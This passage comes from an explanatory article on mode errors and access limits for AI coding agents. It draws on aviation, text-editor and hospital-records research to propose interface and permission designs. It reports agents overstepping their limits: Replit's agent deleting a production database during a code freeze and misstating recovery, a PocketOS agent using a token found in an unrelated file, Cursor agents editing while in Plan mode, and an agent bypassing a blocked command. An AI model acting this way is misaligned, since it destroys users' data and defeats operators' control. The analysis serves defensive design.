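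The crew had several chances to notice the descent. The vertical speed indicator was at the end of its scale and had turned amber. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) explains their failure partly by missed cross-checks, a sudden rise in workload, and displays that suited normal flight but gave too weak a warning after an error. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. The A320 marked each mode change with a box around the new mode's name for ten seconds, but a pilot could read the name only when looking almost straight at it. A pilot who had pressed the wrong button would have had the even harder task of noticing that an expected change had not happened.

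### When the risk is high, and what applies to agents

Five conditions recur in these cases. The last column of the table is an inference, since none of this research involved AI agents.

| Condition | Earlier example | Likely counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Many modes | Cockpit automation with several ways to do one task | Combinations of permission mode, account, folder and environment |
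| Similar inputs | The same 33 clicks for an angle or a speed | The same sentence deletes test data or customer data |
| Weak or distant indicators | Small mode letters on the A320 panel; no cruise control light | A connection name outside the operator's view |
| Changes without command | The cruise control takes over again at 40 | The agent switches to another folder, account or state file |
| Delayed consequences | Ten miles of driving before the jolt | The operator sees the result after dozens of actions |

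The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Both Monk and Sellen's group tested indicators directly by changing the feedback and counting errors. The evidence for the other conditions comes more from accidents, incidents, studies of pilots and analysis of how the devices work.

Andre and Degani's structural argument should carry over best to AI agents. They maintain that some designs produce mode errors in any device or industry because of how the device's internal states relate to what the interface shows. A designer can check an agent for this problem without an experiment by listing the states in which the same instruction would have different results and seeing whether any two look identical to the operator.

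The laboratory effects may be larger or smaller for people operating agents. Sellen's participants typed continuously, had two modes to track and went back to the editor every few seconds. An operator may write one sentence and return twenty minutes later to an agent that has since changed several things. A coloured border might help her more than the pink screen helped the vi users, because she has to reorient herself from scratch. It might also help her less, because she could stop noticing it within a week.

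### The case for keeping modes

Sellen and colleagues doubt that designers can abolish modes altogether, as some have wanted to. Even the Macintosh of their day, which people called modeless, had dialog boxes and a cursor whose function depended on its position. They point out that programs keep gaining functions while the number of basic actions available to the user stays about the same, so some actions have to serve more than one purpose. Without modes, vi would need separate keys or key combinations for moving the cursor, and a universal remote for four devices would need many more buttons.

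Indirect mode changes, which the automation makes by itself, can also protect people. The A320's autopilot would have left vertical speed mode for safety if Air Inter 148 had gone about four knots over the speed limit for its flap setting, but the aircraft never reached that speed.

Andre and Degani warn that adding modes can make a product less useful if people cannot tell them apart, and they ask for at least clear feedback about the active mode. Removing a mode from an agent may replace one error with another. If the engineer had to name a database in every instruction instead of selecting one, she could not forget which was selected. But after a morning of typing "production", she might type it again out of habit.

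## Designing an agent's modes and showing its target

Andre and Degani's approach suggests that a designer list the states that can change an instruction's result. The list will include states that have a name and a menu, along with some that have neither, such as the folder the agent is working in.

### An inventory of modes

Claude Code has six permission modes. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and later documentation. Its last column gives a fact about each mode that an operator could not guess from the mode's name.

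| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What the name leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | Anything the operator's allow rules cover also runs |
| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands in the working directory | These commands include deletion |
| Plan | Reads, and usually commands that a classifier approves | In some sessions the harness does not block edits |
| Auto | Most actions, unless the classifier blocks them | The harness ignores some allow rules |
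| Don't ask | Reads and pre-approved tools | The harness refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few prompts remain, such as before deletion of the home directory |

The undeclared modes are harder to list because no menu contains them. The examples below are invented, apart from Grigorev's state file.

| State | One instruction with two possible results | How it can change unnoticed |
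|---|---|---|
| Working directory | "Delete the build folder" removes this project's folder or another's | The agent changes folder for one step and stays there |
| Account | "Shut down the idle servers" affects a trial account or a customer's | Someone logs in to another account in a second window |
| Credentials | "Tidy up the storage" fails with a read-only token and deletes files with a broader one | The agent finds the broader token in a file |
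| Branch | "Push the fix" updates a draft or the released version | The agent switches branches to compare two files |
| Loaded state file | "Terraform destroy" removes duplicates or a whole business | The agent unpacks an archive |
| Session with the keyboard | "Yes, go ahead" approves one plan or another | A different window comes to the front |

An undeclared mode can also determine a declared one. In the VS Code editor, a session in a worktree (a separate working copy of the project) always runs tool calls without confirmation, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Claude Code's desktop app remembers the mode the operator last picked for each folder, except Plan. Someone who starts a session in another folder may therefore also change the mode while thinking only about the folder.

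For each entry, the designer should record who or what can change the state and where the operator can see it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents involving three coding agents from public reports. In 17 of them, a control existed and worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. One user kept safety rules in a subfolder, and they loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups. No report of the 30 incidents describes anyone noticing the problem before the action began.

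### Claude Code's mode switch

In a terminal, the operator changes mode with Shift+Tab. Each press moves to the next mode, from Manual to Accept edits, then Plan, then any optional modes. The status bar shows the current mode, for example "auto mode on".

The order of the modes creates a risk. According to Anthropic's documentation, stepping to Auto takes effect without a confirmation. If the operator has also made Bypass available, it comes just before Auto, so one press too few leaves her in a mode with almost no checks instead of one with a classifier.

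Shift+Tab, the shortcut for changing modes, also has two meanings. In Plan mode it normally leaves the mode without approving anything, but while a finished plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. An operator who wants to back out can therefore make a mode error and start the edits.

Claude Code's Manual mode was labeled "default" until early July 2026. Anthropic's release notes list the new name, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) places the change in version 2.1.200. The old label didn't describe what the mode does, and it would have become misleading in August, when Anthropic made Auto the starting mode on several of its plans. Settings files still use the old word, so `"defaultMode": "default"` can now select a mode that is not the built-in default. Labels also differ between apps. Accept edits appears as "Edit automatically" in the VS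 Code extension. Cloud sessions pre-approve file edits in every mode, so their menu shows "Accept edits" for the setting that appears as Manual in a terminal.

Allow rules, which operators write to pre-approve certain commands, complicate the change from Auto to Manual. When an operator enters Auto, the harness sets aside rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier. It restores the rules when she leaves. An operator who switches to Manual before delicate work expects closer control, but if she has allowed every Python command, those commands now run with neither a classifier nor a prompt. This may be common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 49.5 per cent of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands. The figure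 was 43 per cent for rules covering interpreters such as Python, and 5 per cent for rules allowing any shell command. A notice on leaving Auto could list the restored rules.

Plan mode has a similar problem. The harness normally blocks edits until the operator approves the plan. But in a terminal session where Bypass is available, the model is only instructed not to edit, and any edit it attempts runs without a prompt. The interface shows "plan mode on" in both cases.

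An operator following a session on her phone may see the wrong mode. The session never reports Bypass to the remote app, so if someone switches to Bypass at the terminal, the app keeps showing the earlier mode.

### When planning turns into editing

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a planning mode. Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes how the agent studies the code, asks questions and writes a plan, which the operator then reviews and clicks to build. Since version 2.4, the agent itself can request a change of mode, according to a reply in the forum thread *Plan mode default not working*.

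Users have complained on the company's forum that sessions switched from planning to editing without their consent. These are individual reports, and the company could not reproduce all of them.

In *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, a user of a December 2025 version of Cursor describes asking the agent, in Plan mode, to put some commands in a deployment script. The user wanted this added to the plan, but reports that the agent edited the script and committed the changes, and that the mode button switched from "plan" to "agent" by itself. The agent's working text still contained reminders that Plan mode was active. Cursor replied that it knew about the issue and was working on a fix.

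In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* (2026), Paul Baumgarten reports that when he replied "let's use it" to a suggested heading, Cursor's agent carried out the whole plan. Cursor's staff asked whether he had allowed automatic mode changes and could not reproduce the fault. They later wrote that an update had addressed it.

In a third thread, *Plan mode*, the company attributed the problem to plan mode having all tools enabled. The boundary between planning and doing therefore depended on how the model interpreted a message, "not strict logic". The user made no slip in typing "Let's use it", which has two reasonable readings. The model's interpretation changed the mode, so this was an indirect mode change.

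Blocking a mode change can also cause problems. In *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore*, ibutab (2026) complains that the agent no longer moved from planning to building when asked. Cursor's staff thought the user had probably once chosen "Don't ask again" or "Never", which made the program silently reject every such switch. At the time, the interface offered no way to undo that choice. In another thread, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user asked for Plan mode in the prompt, turned to other work and came back to find that the agent had recorded a refusal. Cursor explained that approvals for a mode change expire after 15 seconds, and the agent may then receive a message that the operator rejected the change. The session therefore stayed out of the more cautious mode the user had requested, only because the user hadn't answered in time.

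### Design rules and what they cost

A designer can begin by removing modes. Five permission modes and two databases already make ten states in which the same instruction can run, and every new distinction multiplies that number. The designer can merge modes that operators don't need to tell apart, and an administrator can hide those that a team never uses. This leaves operators with coarser choices, and people who lose a middle setting may switch to the next more permissive one.

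**Names should state the effect.** The names of the three built-in profiles in OpenAI's Codex mostly do this. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists them as "read-only", "workspace" and "danger-full-access". According to GitHub (2026), VS Code's levels in April were Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. For its main agent they are now Manual, Assisted and Allow all, whose effects are easier to guess. "Don't ask" is a poor name because it doesn't make clear whether an action will be allowed or refused. The Claude Code mode with that name refuses any action that lacks approval, but "don't ask again" on one of Claude Code's prompts grants permission, and in Cursor the same words apparently meant a standing refusal. A short, clear name can still imply too much. "Read-only" in Codex describes commands on the local machine, but an operator may think it covers connected services as well. Renaming a mode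 also leaves instructions and settings files with the old name in circulation.

The interface should show the active mode and target next to the box where the operator types, so that she sees them before she acts, as the vi users saw the pink screen. The display should read these values from the harness or the live connection, because a label written by the model can repeat the operator's mistake. A wrong label is worse than none because it confirms a false belief. A permanent label also takes up space, and people may stop noticing it.

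**Switching to a more permissive mode should require a deliberate act.** Shift+Tab could switch only to stricter modes, and more permissive ones could require a typed command. Claude Code already works partly this way, since an operator can enter Bypass only if she enabled it when the session started. But once she accepts the Bypass warning, later sessions skip it. Claude Code's shell prompts can also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one command and changes the mode for all later ones in a single choice.

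An agent's interface should never reduce the operator's control because she has not responded. Claude Code now waits for the operator to answer its questions unless she turns on a timeout. Classmethod points out that with the timeout on, the dialog takes whichever option is highlighted when the time runs out. These measures interrupt operators, as ibutab's complaint shows, and those who tire of the interruptions can start in the loosest mode and stay there. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in Bypass, but does not show that interruptions are the reason.

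Permissive modes should also expire, because people forget modes that stay on by themselves, as they do with Caps Lock but not Shift. In Claude Code's VS Code extension, a choice of Bypass lasts for one conversation, while a choice of Auto carries over to the next. Expiry is itself an indirect mode change, so it should happen between tasks, with a notice, and only towards a stricter mode. If a mode expires during a task, it may halt an unattended job in the middle of a migration. The designer also has to check that the new mode is stricter, since moving a session from Auto to Manual could bring back the rule that lets Python run unchecked.

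**The harness should enforce the mode.** A model may ignore an instruction not to edit, so the harness should withhold the editing tools. Cursor's Ask mode has only search tools, and the company recommended it to users whose agents kept making edits when asked to plan. A strict block can make planning harder, because an agent may need to run a program to find out how it behaves. Claude Code usually has the classifier review such commands instead of blocking them outright.

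Enforcement in code can fail too. Yan describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who wrote rules against deleting branches and confirmed in the program's list that 14 deny rules were active. The agent still deleted a branch twice, because the program loaded the rules without applying them to shell commands. A team should test a block by having the agent attempt the forbidden action on something disposable.

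### Parallel sessions and the open-records trial

Operators who run several sessions can send a correct instruction to the wrong one. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own organisation, Microsoft, who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight most often ran three sessions at once. The developers missed sessions that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on which feature.

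An obvious remedy is to cap the number of sessions. Hospitals have tried something similar. A doctor with several patients' records open may order a drug in the wrong one, so US guidance recommended that systems display one record at a time. The concern had some basis. A 2013 study, cited in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), attributed most wrong-patient orders to interruptions. Doctors switched to another record to deal with the interruption and were sometimes still in it when they placed the next order.

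Jason Adelman and colleagues (2019) tested the limit in a randomised trial at a large health system in New York. They assigned 3,356 clinicians to have either one record or up to four open at a time, and followed them from October 2015 to April 2017. The trial covered more than 12 million orders in about 4.5 million order sessions, each a series of orders by one clinician for one patient. The researchers counted an error when a clinician placed an order, withdrew it and soon placed it for a different patient. This measure misses errors the clinician didn't notice.

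The limit made no detectable difference. Errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions in the group limited to one record and 88.0 in the group allowed up to four. The odds ratio was 1.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20), so the data are compatible with anything from a 10 per cent reduction in the odds of error to a 20 per cent increase. *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable*, published by AHRQ, the US agency that funded the research, concludes that the trial did not support the recommendation.

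Clinicians in the trial who were free to open four records had only one open in 66.2 per cent of their order sessions, which diluted the comparison. The emergency departments provide a better test. There, the group allowed up to four records had more than one open in almost two thirds of order sessions, but its error rate was 161.3 per 100,000, against 157.8 under the limit. An observational study by Kannampallil, Manning and Chestek, *Effect of number of open charts on intercepted wrong-patient medication orders* (2018), found no significant reduction when an emergency department lowered its limit from four to two. Another observational study, *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order entry* (2020), found no effect across 13 emergency departments.

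The limit also caused new problems. Southern, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records*, surveyed the trial's participants, and 43 per cent responded. Satisfaction was 42.7 per cent with one record and 96.2 per cent with up to four. Clinicians under the limit described using colleagues' logins, opening records on several computers and copying notes onto paper. They also reported forgotten tasks and abandoned orders. Weatherford and colleagues removed the limit when they revised the national guide.

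The result is a reason not to make a one-session cap the standard remedy for agents. Operators would probably find similar workarounds, such as a second terminal or computer, and would then have no single view of all their sessions. But the result does not show that ten sessions are as safe as one, because nobody in the trial was allowed more than four records, and an agent session can keep changing things while the operator looks elsewhere.

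The revised guide gives stronger support to displaying the patient's photograph. In a simulation, clinicians recognised sooner that they were in the wrong record when it included a photo, and two large non-randomised studies found fewer wrong-patient orders with photos. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, report 40 per cent lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event with photos in a children's hospital system, after adjusting for patient, provider and context. An agent session can display a name the operator chose, a fixed colour and the name of its repository, but it is unknown whether these work as well as a photograph.

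An overview of all sessions may not be enough to make users feel more in control. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need an answer. On average, 16 developers doing short coding tasks completed tickets 63 per cent faster with it and supervised one more agent at peak. Neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting agents improved significantly.

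### One screen, before and after

The engineer from the beginning comes back from lunch to a session still connected to production. Her screen shows her instruction above Claude Code's usual footer, which Anthropic showed in yellow when it introduced Auto mode:

```
Clean up the test database and delete anything older than a month.

auto mode on (shift+tab to cycle)
```

The footer is accurate, but it doesn't show her which database the instruction will reach. The classifier might still block the deletion. However, Claude Code removes tool call results when it sends its own requests to the classifier. If the server's name appears only in those results, the classifier's input contains no evidence that this is production.

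A redesigned screen could look like this:

```
PRODUCTION: customers-db (this login can delete)
Session: invoice fixes | Folder: billing | Branch: main
Asks before every change

Clean up the test database and delete anything older than a month.

[Run on PRODUCTION]   [Switch to test]
```

The first line comes from the live connection and shows what the login permits, which would also help an operator who is wrong about a token. The second identifies the session, and the third describes the mode's effect instead of naming the mode. The button repeats the target where she acts.

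The harness can also compare the wording of her instruction with the target. Here it would hold the instruction and prompt her to specify the database. This check would sometimes interrupt her unnecessarily, for example when she asks the agent to copy the test settings to production.

The production connection could also lapse after half an hour without input, so she would have returned from lunch to a session on the test copy. She would then have to reconnect whenever she resumed production work. She might also make the opposite error and change test data that she believes is live, but that is usually easier to repair.

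A team can build part of this now. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code passes details such as the session's name, worktree and repository to a script that draws a custom status line. The script could look up which database is connected itself. But the line disappears while a permission prompt is open, so the prompt has to name the database too. The script runs only at certain moments, such as after a new message from the agent, so the line can be out of date if someone changes the connection elsewhere.

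This screen is untested. To test it, a colleague could leave sessions connected to different databases and ask operators, just before they press Enter, where the instruction will go. The team could compare the number of wrong answers with the old and new screens, and repeat the test after a few weeks, once operators are used to the labels.

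## Limiting what an agent can reach

Most of the redesigned screen helps the engineer only if she reads it, but limiting the agent's scope (the files, accounts, systems and operations it can reach) works even if she doesn't. Suppose her agent logs in to the production database with an account that can read data but not delete it. She comes back from lunch, types the same instruction and presses Enter. The database rejects the deletion and the agent reports an error, so the same slip as before wastes only a minute of her time.

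An access limit needs attention only once, when someone sets it up, whereas warnings and prompts need the operator's attention every time they appear. The limit doesn't prevent errors within the access it allows, so an agent that is allowed to delete test data can still delete the wrong test data.

### The principle of least privilege

Security engineers choose such limits by the principle of least privilege, which says that a user or program should have only the access it needs for the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of token that covers whole repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools. All of them work in every repository the user can open, and 16 can make changes. To summarize one repository's open issues, the agent needs only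 two tools, both read-only.

Excess access is common outside agents too. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Limiting access is harder with agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an ordinary app has a known job and can have an access policy to match, whereas a language model can do the work of many different programs. In practice, an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whatever the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to fit permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity.

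Against slips, a team can apply the principle in this order:

1. Separate development from production.
2. Issue credentials for one task.
3. Separate reading from writing and deleting.
4. Make access expire.
5. Cap the number or value of the items a task can affect.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent of Replit, an online development platform. Nine days in, the agent deleted the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data.

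Lemkin also had a false belief. According to SaaStr, the team never imagined that the preview and the live app shared a database. This was a mistake in Reason's terms, and it meant that every experiment ran on live data.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, instead trace the deletion to an overly broad sandbox setting that let the agent write to production during a development task, and present it as a case of scope that had widened step by step. SaaStr's account doesn't fit this explanation well, because the app had only one database. An agent developing an app usually has to write to its database, so a narrower setting would have stopped the work. Separation comes first in the list because nobody can limit the agent's write access to one database until there are two.

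Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces. He called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that the company had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but not the production one, which it reads through a read-only copy.

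An operator can still lose live data in this arrangement. When she publishes a new version, Replit updates the production database to match structural changes in the development database, such as a deleted column. It flags changes that could remove data, lets her try them on a copy and waits for her approval. But if she has renamed a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, publishing drops the data in it. The separation covers only the databases that Replit manages. If an operator has connected an outside database, the live app may use that one instead.

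### Credentials for one task

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but an agent working in staging deleted the production database on 24 April 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The agent used a token that it found in an unrelated file. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, explains that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains. A token restricted to those tasks could not have deleted the database.

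Someone has to decide which permissions each task needs, and an automatic method gets this wrong fairly often. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used 600 synthetic task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the minimum set of permissions it needed out of 15, and a small language model learned to predict that set from the description. Noyan then measured how much access each method removed compared with granting everything, counting riskier permissions up to three times as heavily. Limits set by department removed 27.9 per cent, and adding the model raised this to 84.4 per cent.

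However, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in about 21 per cent of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, did so in 11 per cent but granted more excess access. Neither met the standard Noyan had set for deployment, a rate below 10 per cent with high precision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such mechanisms by false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks they prevent.

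Another weakness of the classifier is that it derives permissions from the task description, so if the operator types "production" when she means "staging", it will probably grant access to production. Noyan warns that it will grant too much access when an attacker has tampered with the description, and an honest slip should have the same effect. To catch a wrong target, the limit has to be set independently of the task description, for example through a login that someone chose when setting up the project.

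### Operations, time and quantity

Many tasks, such as investigating a customer's complaint, need only read access to production. Platforms' permission categories help limit access, but they may not isolate the most dangerous operation. According to Parkinson and colleagues, AWS sorts every action into list, read, tagging, write or permissions management, and GitHub's roles run from read through write to admin. Neither system separates out deletion, so a team that wants an agent to add records but never remove them has to exclude deletion explicitly.

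Expiring access protects against the lapse of forgetting to withdraw it when it is no longer needed. Railway, which hosted the database, describes the PocketOS token as long-lived in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on disk.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more within limits set by its owner. Each grant of extra access expires, and while it lasts it draws on a budget that refills over time. Stronger permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Repeated requests increase the amount used, and the agent can see these amounts when it plans. This might steer an agent towards a read-only tool where one is enough. In a study they cite, 6 of 11 agents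 chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of scenarios. They leave open how well the scheme would work in practice.

A cap on quantity can stop an action on the wrong target even when the system can't tell which target is right. Suppose the test database has 400 rows older than a month and production has two million. A cap of 1,000 deleted rows per task would allow the intended clean-up and stop the mistaken one. A cap of ten new resources would have stopped Grigorev's first, unwanted "apply".

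Whether a cap prevents damage depends on what it limits. The PocketOS agent deleted one volume with one call, so a cap on the amount of data or the number of customers affected could have stopped it, but a cap on the number of calls or volumes would not have. Large legitimate jobs will also hit a cap, so the operator needs a way to raise it for a single task.

### Boundaries on effects and filters on commands

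A harness can control a command by its text or by its effects. A filter compares the text with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks the operator. A boundary restricts which files or accounts the command can touch, however it is worded. The difference matters a lot for mode errors, because the engineer's deletion command may be identical for the test database and for production, so a filter that allows one allows the other. A login without permission to delete from production blocks the command only there.

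Zhong and colleagues found that in 52 of the 290 collected reports, a filter failed because it could not determine a command's effects. Several commands can have the same effect, and what a command does can depend on its arguments and surroundings. Adding rules doesn't solve this. Some harnesses already ship with more than a hundred default rules, in thousands of lines of code. Grigorev told Rootly about an agent that was blocked from using one deletion command and got the same result another way. He concluded that an agent should have no access to production. Filters may still stop some common accidents with little effort, but they are a poor final safeguard.

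Sandboxes limit what commands can affect by confining them to certain files, but these limits often don't suit the work. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports of such mismatches. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds that legitimately needed files outside the project folder. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off permanently. Sandboxes also left everything inside the boundary unprotected, including the project's own files.

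The researchers attribute 130 reports to rigid policies, though some of these reports also appear in the other groups. Loose policies allowed the harm directly, while strict policies blocked tasks until users disabled the protections. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user needed the protection off only for that clean-up, so the files might have been saved if it had switched back on automatically afterwards.

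### Refining access as the agent works

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, so that users don't have to choose between loose and strict policies in advance. Its access rules attach to paths, and the user refines them during the work, an approach the researchers call progressive permission.

Each file or folder has one of five policies: allow, ask, read-only, deny, or allow reading but ask before writing. A folder's policy covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command touches a path whose policy is "ask", the filesystem pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can decide on just this access or make a rule for later ones. If nobody answers in time, the filesystem denies the access. The agent can't change the rules or approve its own requests.

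On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99 per cent of the time and needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS. Codex also needed 0.4, so path rules are not the only way to keep interruptions low. These results don't show whether people make good decisions at the prompts, because a program played the user and always allowed the action, choosing not to be asked again where that option existed. Rules on local paths also wouldn't have helped the engineer, whose database is on a server. The equivalent there would be rules for each database and table.

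Path rules make "don't ask again" safer. In one of the researchers' examples, Codex asked to edit a single file and offered to stop asking about any editing command of that type. A rule for the file's path would have covered only that file.

### How scope widens

Standing permissions accumulate unless they are regularly removed, a problem Wang and colleagues call scope creep. Choosing "always allow" avoids an interruption now, but the permission remains for every later task. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow scope again. YoloFS lets the user delete rules at any time, but it keeps the remaining rules for future sessions, so they could accumulate too.

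Operators usually correct an agent's permissions by widening them. When permissions are too narrow, a task fails immediately and somebody expands them, but excess permissions can go unnoticed for years because everything still works. A harness could counter this by letting unused permissions lapse and by listing, at the start of a session, what earlier choices now allow the agent to do.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 papers and 26 security plugins. They argue that every existing mechanism trades security against the effort it requires from people.

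| Mechanism | Systems using it | Burden on the operator | Security, as Wang and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | 16 of 21 | Moderate | Moderate, and it declines as scope widens |
| Runtime approval | 15 of 21 | Highest | High |
| Written policies | 14 of 21 | High | Moderate to high if formal, weak in plain language |

The counts come from public documentation, and the ratings are the researchers' judgement. Their high rating for approval depends on the operator reading each prompt, but they also describe users who have become "OK-button machines". Scope probably deserves a better rating than approval against slips, because it still works when the operator approves by habit. Plain-language policies, like Lemkin's eleven warnings, rely on the model to follow them.

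### A minimum for small teams

Tightly restricting what an agent can reach takes time and money, and Grigorev argues against too much of it. He told Rootly that if he had a team for each service, he would certainly use separate AWS accounts for development and production. Because he works alone, he considers separate accounts overkill, along with a pipeline in which he would approve his own changes. He settled for separate Terraform projects, deletion protection and a nightly backup that does not depend on the database.

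His objection is reasonable, but it applies more to the measures that take a lot of effort than to the easy ones. These minimums are a suggestion based on the cases above, and each row adds to the one before it.

| Situation | Minimum |
|---|---|
| One person, no live users | The agent works in one folder, with no powerful tokens stored where it can read them |
| One person, live users | The agent has no login that can change production; backups are out of its reach |
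| Small team with customer data | Production has its own account; task credentials expire; deletions have a cap |
| Several teams | Production changes go through a reviewed pipeline; a second person checks each grant of access |

Grigorev's measures fall slightly short of the second row. An agent with his full AWS credentials can still reach production, and could presumably turn off the deletion protection too. Giving the agent a login with fewer permissions would close most of that gap without a second account or a pipeline, but he would then have to run production changes himself, which makes the agent less convenient. Platforms can also do some of this work for their users, as Replit did when it separated the databases for all of them.

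### When the error is in the scope

Setting the wrong scope can defeat all of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, plus a separate scheme for third-party apps. The PocketOS token was the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane did not know how much the token allowed, so his error was a mistake rather than a slip.

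A slip could have produced the same token. Someone who knows all the token types and means to choose "project" may click "account" because she chose it for the last three tokens. The token then works for the intended task, so she sees no sign of the mistake. The administrator of Kiro's role, which was unexpectedly broad, may have made this kind of slip.

A narrower token might not have saved PocketOS either. Abdelwahab describes account, workspace and project tokens as differing in where they work, and he mentions no limit on what they can do there. A token for the production project might therefore have been able to delete the database as well as manage domains. Crane complained that Railway did not let him restrict a token by operation, a gap he could not have closed by being more careful.

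The screen that creates a token can expose such errors by listing what the token can do before the operator confirms: "This token can delete 6 databases, including customers-db." Preselecting a narrow scope would also help. For permissions already in use, *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test for the rules that code repositories give to agents. The test runs the same task with the full set of permissions and with one removed. If the task still succeeds, the removed permission may be unnecessary. A permission that only rare tasks need could produce the same result, so someone should check before revoking it.

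A team can test a new token by using it to try something it should not allow, such as deleting an empty database created for the test. If the deletion succeeds, the token is too broad.

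## Why people approve actions they should stop

Some work requires an agent's scope to include dangerous actions. The engineer's agent, for instance, must be able to delete rows to clean up a test database. Many teams rely on approval prompts to control such actions, but a prompt protects the database only if the operator refuses bad requests, and people often approve them.

### How approval becomes a habit

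Habitual approval is a capture slip, in which a frequent action replaces the intended one. Suppose an operator means to read every prompt and refuse anything harmful. She sees 40 prompts to run tests, list files and install packages, and she rightly allows them all. Reading them never changes her answer, so she gradually stops reading, and pressing "allow" becomes automatic. The next prompt is to delete a database table, but it has the same layout and buttons as the others, and she allows it without reading it.

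The habit of approving prompts unread is hard to break because approval is nearly always the right answer. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, an operator who approved everything unread would still be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), distinguish habit from habituation. A habit is a learned response to a cue, repeated because it has worked before. Habituation is an involuntary loss of attention to something seen many times. At an approval prompt, habituation makes the operator less likely to notice that the text has changed, and habit makes her press the key to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the common term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention, but even a well-rested operator can have both problems.

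Some people choose to approve prompts without reading them, which is closer to a violation than to a slip. In a small usability study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

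### What research on security warnings found

Researchers studied this problem in security warnings long before agents existed. Vance and colleagues review eleven earlier experiments, each limited to a single session. In one, from 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately.

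Vance and colleagues studied what happens over weeks, on people's own phones. They built an app store and told students that it had no connection with the research. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose three apps out of ten to install and rank. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including those to delete the user's photos and charge purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started, and were warned in the instructions that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

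The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 warnings, about five a day each. They refused 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start and 64 per cent after three weeks. The rate fell to 55 per cent among the roughly half of students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76 per cent among those who saw a design that kept changing. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of a day or more.

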